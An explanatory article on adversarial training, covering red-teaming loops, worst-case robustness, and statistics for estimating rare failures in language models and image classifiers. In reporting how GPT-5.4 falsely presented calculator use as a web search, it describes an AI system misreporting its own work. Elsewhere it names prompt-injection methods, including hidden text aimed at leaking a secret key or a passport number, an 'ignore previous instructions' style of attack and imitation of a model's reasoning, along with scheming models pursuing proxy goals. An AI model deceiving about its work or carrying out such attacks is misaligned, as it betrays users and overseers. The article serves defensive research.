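# How well adversarial training has removed rare failures from AI systems

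## Adversarial training and what it means to eliminate a failure

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning systems more reliable. Developers search for inputs on which a system fails, train it on those inputs, and usually then search again. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have studied whether developers can find and remove rare failures this way, first in image classifiers and later in text filters, programs that play the board game Go, and the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. How far they have succeeded depends a good deal on the definition of success, which varies across the published results.

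### Why ordinary training leaves rare failures in place

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower its average loss over the training set. The loss on each example is a number that is higher for worse outputs. A rare failure has little effect on this average. Suppose a model fails on one in a million of the inputs it would meet in normal use, and its developers train it on 100,000 examples of such use. There is about a 90% chance that the training set contains no failing input, in which case nothing in training directly counteracts the failure. If the set contains one failing input, the loss on that input has a weight of only 1/100,000 in the average.

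Testing can miss a failure for reasons other than its rarity. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, point out that a deployed system may also meet inputs unlike anything in its training data, because the world has changed or because somebody is trying to break it. A failure that almost never happens by chance can also be easy to produce on purpose. Given a photograph that a standard image classifier labels correctly, a simple program can often find a change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice but makes the classifier get it wrong. A random sample of photographs would almost never include one altered in this way, which is why researchers search for failures deliberately instead of waiting for them to appear.

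### The loop of attack, label, retrain and attack again

In adversarial training, an attacker, which may be a person, a program or another model, looks for inputs on which the current version of the system fails. A person or an automatic check then confirms that each output was a failure and, where necessary, supplies the output the system should have given. The developers retrain the system on these labelled examples, mixed with ordinary data so that it does not get worse at its normal work. The attacker then searches for failures in the retrained system, because testing it on the old examples can show only whether it has learned to handle those and similar ones.

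Altered images are easy to label, because a picture of a cat with invisible changes still shows a cat. Text is harder to label. To train a classifier to reject story continuations in which somebody gets hurt, Ziegler and colleagues had to pay people to judge each continuation.

OpenAI now runs the loop with models as both attacker and defender. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from its user's task. Each round of training starts with a task, a defending model, one place where the attacker may write, and a malicious goal such as sending a secret key to an outside address. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, revises them based on the results, and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject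 attacks that break the rules. The defender then works through its task with the hidden text in place. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) updates both models, rewarding the attacker if the attack succeeds and the defender if it resists the attack and also finishes the user's task.

Early in training, the attacker wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later, it wrote text that imitated the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender mistook the attacker's plan for its own. In preliminary runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of tricks. The OpenAI team found that training it against many defenders kept its attacks varied. This variety matters because the training can correct only the failures that the attacker finds.

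### The worst-case objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training into mathematical form. For one normal input, the worst loss that an attacker can cause is

$$W(\theta,\, x,\, y)\;=\;\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y),$$

and the aim of training is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,W(\theta,\, x,\, y)\,\big].$$

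Here *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label, and 𝒟 is the distribution of inputs and labels in normal use. δ is a change to the input, and 𝒮 is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as altering each pixel by at most some small amount. *L* is the loss and θ the model's parameters. The first line describes the attack and the second the training. For each normal input, the attacker picks the permitted change that gives the highest loss (max). 𝔼 denotes the average of those worst losses over normal inputs, and training looks for the parameters that make this average as small as possible (min). Without the maximum and δ, the formula describes ordinary training.

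An attacker cannot add a small number to a sentence, so for language models 𝒮 is the set of texts the attacker may submit. In the OpenAI work, 𝒮 includes roughly any text that fits in one tool result or in a few files with no special authority.

The formula gives the word "eliminate" a strict meaning. If the worst-case loss is practically zero, no permitted change to a normal input will make the model fail, including changes nobody has thought of yet. The guarantee covers only changes in 𝒮. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the version of the problem that allows only small pixel changes "highly limited" as a picture of real threats, but defend it as a well-defined place to start.

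The greater difficulty is that nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network. To estimate an average, as Carlini and colleagues note, one can draw a few hundred or a few thousand samples and take the mean. A maximum over a vast set allows no such shortcut. Any real attack finds *some* permitted change, call it δ′, and all that follows is

$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta',\, y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

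In practice, adversarial training lowers the loss under a given attack, and the worst-case loss may or may not fall with it. The loss under that attack can fall because the bad inputs are gone or because the attack no longer finds them. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the second outcome "obscurity to an adversary" and showed that it was common enough to worry about. They cut the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to near zero by using attacks that did not rely on the model's gradients (the directions in which small changes to an input raise the loss fastest).

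### Four results that go by the name "more robust"

With the true maximum out of reach, developers report things they can measure. Four different measurements tend to appear under the same heading.

The *ordinary failure rate* is how often the system fails in normal use, when nobody is trying to make it fail. An *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, on which the system fails. The attacks can be fixed or adaptive. A *fixed attack* is one chosen before the developers trained the defence and left unchanged afterwards, such as a stored file of tricks that worked on an earlier model. An *adaptive attack* is one developed against the defended system itself. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the standard definition, in which the attacker builds the attack after the defence is completely specified and may use any knowledge of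 how it works. If the developers then modify the defence, an adaptive attack must take the new version into account, so each round of training turns the previous round's adaptive attacks into fixed ones. The remaining measurement is the *effort needed to find each failure*, in hours of work, queries to the model or money.

In an invented example, a pharmacy uses a model to approve repeat prescriptions, and a failure is any approval of a drug the patient is allergic to. The developers have 1,000 misleading requests that testers wrote last year. They test the model before and after training it on several thousand new requests in the same style.

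| Measurement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure rate | 1 in 10,000 requests | 1 in 10,000 requests |
| Success rate of fixed attacks (last year's file) | 30% | 0.5% |
| Success rate of adaptive attacks (testers with one hour per attempt) | 90% | 90% |
| Median time for a successful adaptive attack | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |

The requests in the file relied on a few tricks, such as a false note that a doctor had cleared the drug, and the model learned to resist them. Its failures in ordinary use came from misspelt drug names, which the new training data did not contain. Testers who could work against the retrained model still found other tricks, but it took them longer. A report could truthfully claim a sixtyfold improvement or none, depending on which requests were used to measure it.

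The bottom two rows of the table also depend on each other. If the same testers had given up on the same model after fifteen minutes, the adaptive success rate would have dropped sharply after training, so an adaptive success rate should be reported with the testers' time budget.

Real systems show the same kind of split. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on prompt injections that its automated attacks had found. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team first tested the model on 1,799 prompts containing attacks built against its predecessor, Gemini 2.0. These fixed attacks succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. The team then ran its attacks afresh against Gemini 2.5. In one scenario, text hidden in a calendar invitation tried to make the model leak the user's passport number. An attack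 called TAP, which uses a language model to write and refine candidate wordings, succeeded 94.6% of the time in this scenario, compared with 100% against Gemini 2.0. It also needed only 2,160 queries, down from 4,320. But a different adaptive attack in the same scenario, which searched through strings of random-looking tokens, fell from 98.6% to zero. Shi and colleagues write that if the team had stopped at the fixed test, it would have wrongly concluded that the model was more robust than it is.

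Adversarial training did not measurably change the injury classifier's failure rate on ordinary inputs, but attackers needed about twice as long to find each failure.

Other defences show the same gap between fixed and adaptive results as Gemini. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that get a language model to do what it was trained to refuse). Their success rates were above 90% against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. Carlini and colleagues had already written in 2019 that resisting non-adaptive attacks is "necessary but not sufficient", and thought such tests of very limited use. They seem right that passing a fixed test doesn't prove a defence is robust, but these tests still have a modest use in catching old failures that come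 back. Some developers now run both kinds. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI re-ran the jailbreaks it had found in earlier testing periods and also tested the model against its newest automated attackers.

Sometimes the fixed and adaptive measurements improve together. Wallace and colleagues replayed a public competition's human-written prompt injections against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and every one failed. When they let GPT-Red write new attacks for the same scenarios and test drafts on the model, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. This is a far better result than Gemini 2.5's, with two qualifications. At a rate of 4%, an attacker succeeds once every 25 attempts on average, and a program can easily make that many. GPT-Red had also supplied the training attacks, so the result is weaker evidence of how well GPT-5.6 would resist an attacker that uses different methods.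 Shi and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own evaluation, which used the same attack algorithms for training and testing, and they describe the protection against unknown attacks as unquantifiable.

For these reasons, a *residual failure rate*, the rate left after adversarial training, is meaningful only for a named source of inputs. Even a single attacker can produce very different rates. OpenAI's summary, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports a failure rate of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, where the attacker writes in the conversation itself, compared with just under 4% for text hidden in material the model retrieves.

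Developers of released products have mostly stopped promising elimination in the strict sense. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI describes retraining its web browser's agent against newly discovered attacks, and says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its stated aim is to keep raising the cost of an attack. That may be a sensible target against thieves, who give up when attacks stop being profitable, but it is less reassuring where a single failure would be catastrophic or where failures can occur without an attacker.

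### Failures that come from a learned goal

Some failures of this last kind would come from what a model has learned to pursue. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a model that is rewarded for getting gold coins in training environments where coins are the only gold objects. The model might learn to seek gold coins, but it might just as well learn to seek gold things in general, which earns the same reward on every training input. Gold things in general would then be a *proxy goal*, meaning a learned goal that earns high reward in training but differs from the intended goal on other inputs. If gold cupcakes were easier to get than gold coins, a model with this proxy goal would pursue the cupcakes instead of the coins.

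More training on the same inputs cannot separate the two goals, because both earn the same reward. Carlsmith argues in *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)* (2023) that this holds however strongly training selects for maximum reward. An environment with cupcakes does separate the goals, because only coins earn reward there. Carlsmith expects that training on a wide variety of such inputs would count against proxy goals, though not decisively.

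Someone has to think of an input like the cupcakes before a system can be trained on it. Adversarial training searches for inputs on which a system behaves differently from how its makers intended. Cases where people have searched hard therefore give evidence about how many such inputs a determined effort finds, and whether training on them changes the underlying tendency or only the behaviour on the examples found. This evidence is indirect, because most of these systems were making mistakes, and nobody had shown that they were pursuing the wrong goal.

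## What testing can show about a very rare failure

The most direct way to find out whether adversarial training has made a failure rare is to run the retrained system on many inputs from normal use and count the failures. The count is often zero, which limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be but does not show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

If a system fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, looks for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

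$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, *n* clean tests in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Doctors use the same rule, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper written for surgeons, recommends it to anyone inclined to call an operation safe because no patient has yet been harmed.

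To bound a failure rate below one in a million, a team therefore needs about three million tests without a failure. A person or program must also judge each output. At ten seconds each, one person would need about four years of full-time work. If a single failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the team needs about 4.7 million tests. Measuring a rate takes more tests than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million runs.

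Small samples also make it hard to tell whether training helped. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs of the model typically contained no failures before or after training, so the upper bound on the failure rate was 0.15% in both cases. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the training had made the failure rarer.

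In practice the bound can be several times looser than 3/*n*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. The search found none, which ruled out only kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000. This bound is roughly 20/*n* because the team assumed that its audit would detect a behaviour only after it had appeared ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once.

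### Many tries at a small probability

The same reasoning gives the chance of at least one failure in *k* independent tries:

$$1-(1-p)^k \;\approx\; 1-e^{-pk}.$$

Suppose each attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. After 1,000 attempts the chance is 63%, and after 3,000 it is 95%.

The same arithmetic applies to a system that answers a billion requests, even if nobody attacks it. If its failure rate were one in a million, the bound that took three million tests to establish, it would fail about 1,000 times. At one in a billion, it would still have a 63% chance of failing at least once. The rate would have to be about 5 in 100 billion for the system to have a 95% chance of answering all billion requests without a failure. By the rule of three, showing that would take some 58 billion clean tests.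 Sampling can't provide that assurance before release, because the test would have to be far larger than the deployment.

### Where independence breaks down

Both formulas assume that every try has the same chance of failure and that no try affects the next. With language models, the chance of failure often varies between tries, and attackers deliberately make later tries depend on earlier ones.

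Failures cluster on particular inputs. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from variants in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A test set that left out this fraction would have made the model look much more reliable than it was, however many other variants it contained. The rule of three holds only if the tests are a random sample of the inputs the system will meet.

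The chance of failure also differs between requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small chat models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. If every request had carried a 1.6% chance on every draw, the model would have complied with practically all of them within the first thousand draws, but it never complied with about a quarter of them. A single average rate therefore overstates the effect of repeated attempts on the requests a model refuses most reliably and understates it on the others.

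Rewording a request can matter far more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without telling it to make the request more effective. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would comply rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The formula is based on a fixed *p*, but *p* can change when an attacker rewords a request after each refusal. The formula will underestimate the danger if refusals help the attacker choose better wordings, and overestimate it if the provider blocks the account after a few attempts.

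### Estimating rates too low to sample

Researchers have borrowed methods from statistics and physics to estimate rare failures with fewer tests. In *importance sampling*, they deliberately test inputs on which failures are more common, and then correct for having done so. Imagine that the pharmacy model from the earlier example now fails on only one request in a million. All its failures involve misspelt drug names, which appear in one request in 10,000, and it fails on 1% of those. The developers run 2,000 tests, half of them with misspelt names, and see about ten failures. Misspelt names are 5,000 times as common in the tests as in normal use, so each failure counts for only 1/5,000. Ten failures at that weight, divided by 2,000 tests, give one in a million. In general,

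$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\text{failure}] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{Q}}\!\left[\frac{\mathcal{D}(x)}{\mathcal{Q}(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x\text{ causes a failure}]\right],$$

where 𝒟 is the distribution of inputs in normal use, 𝒬 is the distribution the testers draw from, and **1** equals one for a failure and zero otherwise. The weakness is that the testers need to know roughly where the failures are. If this model also failed on some rare combination of drugs, the 2,000 tests would probably miss it and the estimate would be too low.

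With this method, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer runs on their mathematics problems. Angell and colleagues applied it to a model's random outputs instead of its inputs. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected for the change. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, is well suited to adversarial training because it estimates the failure rate both before and after training. It compares the probabilities that the two versions of the model assign to each next word, then shifts the probabilities towards those of the original version and beyond them, until failures are common enough to count. It then extrapolates from these higher failure rates to estimate the rates for the two real versions. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three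 of the directly measured rate. About 1,000 labelled runs were enough to estimate rates down to roughly one in 100,000.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much lower probabilities in much simpler models. They used transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two and four layers, and fed them random strings of tokens, the word fragments that such models process. The stand-in for a failure was the model choosing one particular token as its next output. The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per input type to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs.

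Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods used gradients to find inputs that made the chosen token more likely, and one of the methods adapted a known jailbreak algorithm. They point out that training a model to lower such an estimate is a form of adversarial training, because the estimate is calculated from failing inputs that a search has found. Like adversarial training, the estimate misses any failure the search doesn't find, and it is zero if the search finds no failing inputs.

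*Activation extrapolation* is meant to avoid this problem. It uses activations, the internal numbers a model computes on the way to an output. Wu and Hilton's main version records the final activations for a sample of inputs and splits each into two parts, one of them along a direction that favours the chosen token. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recorded activations yield over four billion artificial ones without more runs of the model. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The sample doesn't need to contain a failing input, but the method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may be false.

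Importance sampling gave the best results in these experiments, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a case for activation methods, and give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

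*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of 10⁻⁸, for example, is the product of eight probabilities of one in ten. The method needs a score for how close the system is to failing. Starting with 2,000 random cases, it keeps the highest-scoring tenth and uses the lowest score among them as a cut-off. It copies these cases until there are 2,000 again, then changes the copies at random while keeping their scores above the cut-off. Each further round uses a higher cut-off. After eight rounds the surviving cases are failures, and multiplying the eight shares gives the estimate. Plain sampling would need 300 million tests without a failure just to show that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁸.

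Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to activations, using Wu and Hilton's small models and range of probabilities. The methods they compared went wrong in different ways:

- Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, because it found no input that produced them.
- Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest outputs.
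- Splitting was less biased on the whole, but its errors varied more from one output to another, and some estimates were over a thousand times too low.

Which method scored best depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates. An estimate of zero for a failure that can occur is probably the worst of these errors for a release decision, because it looks like success.

Splitting also relied on an assumption about how often extreme activations occur. The researchers checked estimates for 12 rare outputs from one type of input. Under their usual assumption, one of the 12 estimates was at least a thousand times too low. Under a bell curve, 11 were. Ordinary samples contain few extreme cases, so they help little in choosing between such assumptions. Parulekar and Liu treat their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guaranteed bounds. Nobody has shown that the methods tested on these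 tiny models stay accurate at such low probabilities in the models companies release.

### Forecasting failures from small tests

A developer may care less about the exact rate than about whether a failure will appear after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict this for Anthropic's Claude models. For each test query, they estimated the probability *pᵢ* that one answer would show the unwanted behaviour. The chance of seeing it at least once across *n* queries is then

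$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which allows each query its own probability. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest values. The researchers therefore took the ten highest in a small test and used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate how much higher the values would go in a larger set.

Forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information used 900 queries to predict the risk of the worst query among 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes tried, the forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, and assumed that later queries would come from the same distribution.

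Williams and colleagues forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the rates after release. Their method cuts off past ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counts misbehaviour in 20 categories. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while falsely presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Assuming that the previous model's rates would continue did about as well overall, although their method was usually better where rates had changed substantially.

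Simulating conversations gives useful evidence about fairly common failures. As the OpenAI team acknowledges, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million. By the repeated-tries formula, it would have about a 10% chance of appearing.

### Why an adaptive attacker defeats these estimates

All these methods need a defined distribution of inputs or outputs and a way to recognise a failure. Wu and Hilton used inputs made of random tokens and checked for a single output token, while OpenAI used recent traffic and a grading model to identify failures.

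An adaptive attacker searches for inputs that cause a failure rather than drawing them from a known distribution. An input that almost never occurs by chance, like the altered photographs described earlier, adds almost nothing to the estimated failure rate, even if it works every time for an attacker who has found it.

As a partial answer, Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the failure rate over a distribution wide enough to include every input the system could meet after release. This could in principle expose even a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of training. But the probabilities become extremely small. Their models had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so a uniformly random string of 100 tokens would match one particular text with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁸. A failure that many texts can trigger would be more likely, but nobody knows in advance how many such texts exist.

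The attacker may also cause a failure that goes unrecognised. Angell and colleagues warn that grading models make mistakes, and that a capable misaligned system could cause harm that a grader misses. An attacker can look for harms that graders miss, for example by splitting a dangerous request into parts that each seem harmless.

A team could list attacks and failures in advance and sample from that list, but it would then be measuring fixed attacks again.

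## Image classifiers: the longest record

Image classifiers are close to a best case for adversarial training because the permitted attacks are precisely defined, a program can search for them quickly, and the correct label for an altered image is normally the same as for the original. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, trucks and ships. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. In the standard test, the attacker may change each number by at most 8. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this test, includes an undefended network that labels 94.78% of the test images correctly before the attack and none of them afterwards.

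Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose that changing any one of an image's 3,072 numbers by 1 moves the loss by 0.0005. An attacker who changes every number by 2, each in the direction that raises the loss, raises it by about 3, which is enough to turn a confident correct answer into a wrong one. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the loss by only about 0.06.

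### Putting the attack inside the training loop

The method of Mądry and colleagues, published at a conference in 2018, attacks every training image afresh each time the network sees it. The attack is called *projected gradient descent* (PGD), and each step follows the rule

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big).$$

Here *xᵗ* is the image after *t* steps and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* shows how the loss changes with each number in the image, and sgn keeps only its sign. The projection Π moves any number outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For CIFAR-10, the attack starts at a random point within the range and takes seven steps of size 2.

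A colour value that is 120 in the original photograph can range from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start puts it at 127. If its gradient is positive, the step raises it to 129 and the projection brings it back to 128. Another value, originally 60, starts at 57 and has a negative gradient. It moves to 55, which is within its range of 52 to 68, so the projection doesn't change it. The program updates all 3,072 values in this way, recalculates the gradient and takes the next step. After the seventh step, training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered image, using the original label.

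Mądry and colleagues checked how thorough this search was by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses were very similar, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better, although isolated points with higher loss might exist.

Their network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. RobustBench lists a version of the model at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a later and stronger set of four attacks, so the original estimate was only slightly too high.

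Training against a weak attack can leave a network vulnerable to stronger ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks at the full perturbation limit, the network learned to handle the narrow set of images those attacks produced but had no resistance to PGD. Researchers still try to make one-step training work because it takes much less computation. In its typical failure, which they call *catastrophic overfitting*, accuracy on clean images stays high while accuracy under a stronger attack falls to almost nothing. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained on basic one-step attacks with a limit of 12 averaged 80% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a stronger fast method that collapses in about half its runs. An added safeguard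 prevented the collapse in all four runs that tested it, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%.

### Six years of progress on CIFAR-10

RobustBench re-tests published models under the same rules. These are some of the milestones for changes of up to 8:

| Year | Main change | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
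| 2019 | A loss that balances clean and attacked accuracy | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network with extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 model is still the best on the leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard's models in July 2026 and found no CIFAR-10 entry from after 2024. It gives the record as 75.28%, the AutoAttack score of MeanSparse, a method that adds a filtering step to the 2024 model. But RobustBench also records an adaptive attack that cut this score to 73.10%, slightly below the 2024 model's score without the filter.

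Even the best model gets 2,629 of the 10,000 test images wrong under AutoAttack, and about 630 of those would be wrong without any attack. The true worst-case error count may be higher. On CIFAR-100, a harder test with 100 classes, the best model on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.22% of clean images and 42.66% of attacked ones.

These gains required a lot of data and computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the 2024 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 photographs in the original training set. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, partly because attacking each image with ten gradient steps makes a round of training take nine times as much computation as usual.

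Adversarial training also tends to make classifiers less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8, the trained models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images. The gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The most robust CIFAR-10 model makes about twelve times as many mistakes on clean images as the best undefended one, which is 99.5% accurate. Some of that difference comes from the design of the networks, but a developer who adopts the robust model still has to accept the extra mistakes.

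### What more data and computing could achieve

To predict further progress, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality. For data of perfect quality, their formula for the loss is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Larger networks and datasets shrink the first two terms but leave *E* unchanged. The fitted curve levels off at about 90% accuracy under attack. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then used to train large models. This is up to a billion times the computing behind the record, so the exact figure deserves little trust. It does suggest that simply scaling up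 current methods won't close the gap, though a better training method might.

Part of the remaining gap came from faulty test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the best network. They judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made the image look like another class. At this image size, a limit of 8 sometimes allows visible changes. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. The human figure rises from 90.5% to 96.5%, assuming that people would correctly classify every image that the network did. Faulty images seem to explain only about a quarter of the network's failures, though the study was small and the judges were not independent.

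### Why rival defences collapsed

Many other defences seemed to do better than PGD training until researchers attacked them properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient from the attacker. For example, a defence might round every colour value to a multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a value then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, then testing the results on the complete system.

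The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes other ways that defences can hide gradients. Some add randomness so that the gradient changes each time it is calculated, and attackers respond by averaging over many random draws. Others pass the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 near the bottom of RobustBench classify 89% to 94% of clean images correctly, but less than 1.5% under attack.

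PGD training was more durable because it left the gradient usable and trained the network on the failures that a strong search found by following it. The search was also rerun after every change to the network, so the attack was always adaptive. The network could still have learned to make the search fail without becoming robust, as happened with one-step attacks. Later attacks of other kinds would have exposed this, but they lowered the network's score only slightly. PGD training is therefore one of the clearer cases in which adversarial training removed failures instead of hiding them. Most of the language-model defences that failed against adaptive attacks had not passed such a test.

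### Other kinds of change

This success applies mainly to the kind of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues also trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that its accuracy dropped sharply when changes slightly exceeded the limit used in training.

Some protection did carry over to attacks with a different kind of limit. The *L₂ norm* measures the overall size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The digit network stayed fairly accurate against PGD attacks limited by L₂ norm, although it had never trained on them. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) attributes this to overlap between the changes the two limits allow. On CIFAR-10, changing all 3,072 values by 8 gives an L₂ norm of about 443, so training already includes some changes that are large by this measure. But an attacker with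 the same L₂ limit could change 100 values by about 44 each, far outside the trained range.

*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models on several kinds of changes to images and reported a "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points. That would be a large loss of protection, but the figure is only a rough guide because some of the paper's model scores differ from RobustBench's.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) dropped the limit on pixel changes. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the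 time, while the majority view of other people matched those choices at least 85% of the time.

The classifiers' scores are weaker evidence against them than they appear, because the average had to be 50%. Whenever two classifiers choose opposite labels, exactly one of them agrees with any given person. The result does show that none of the four was consistently closer to human judgement than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These models resisted small pixel changes, but they evidently still did not classify pictures the way people do.

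### Do robust networks use different features?

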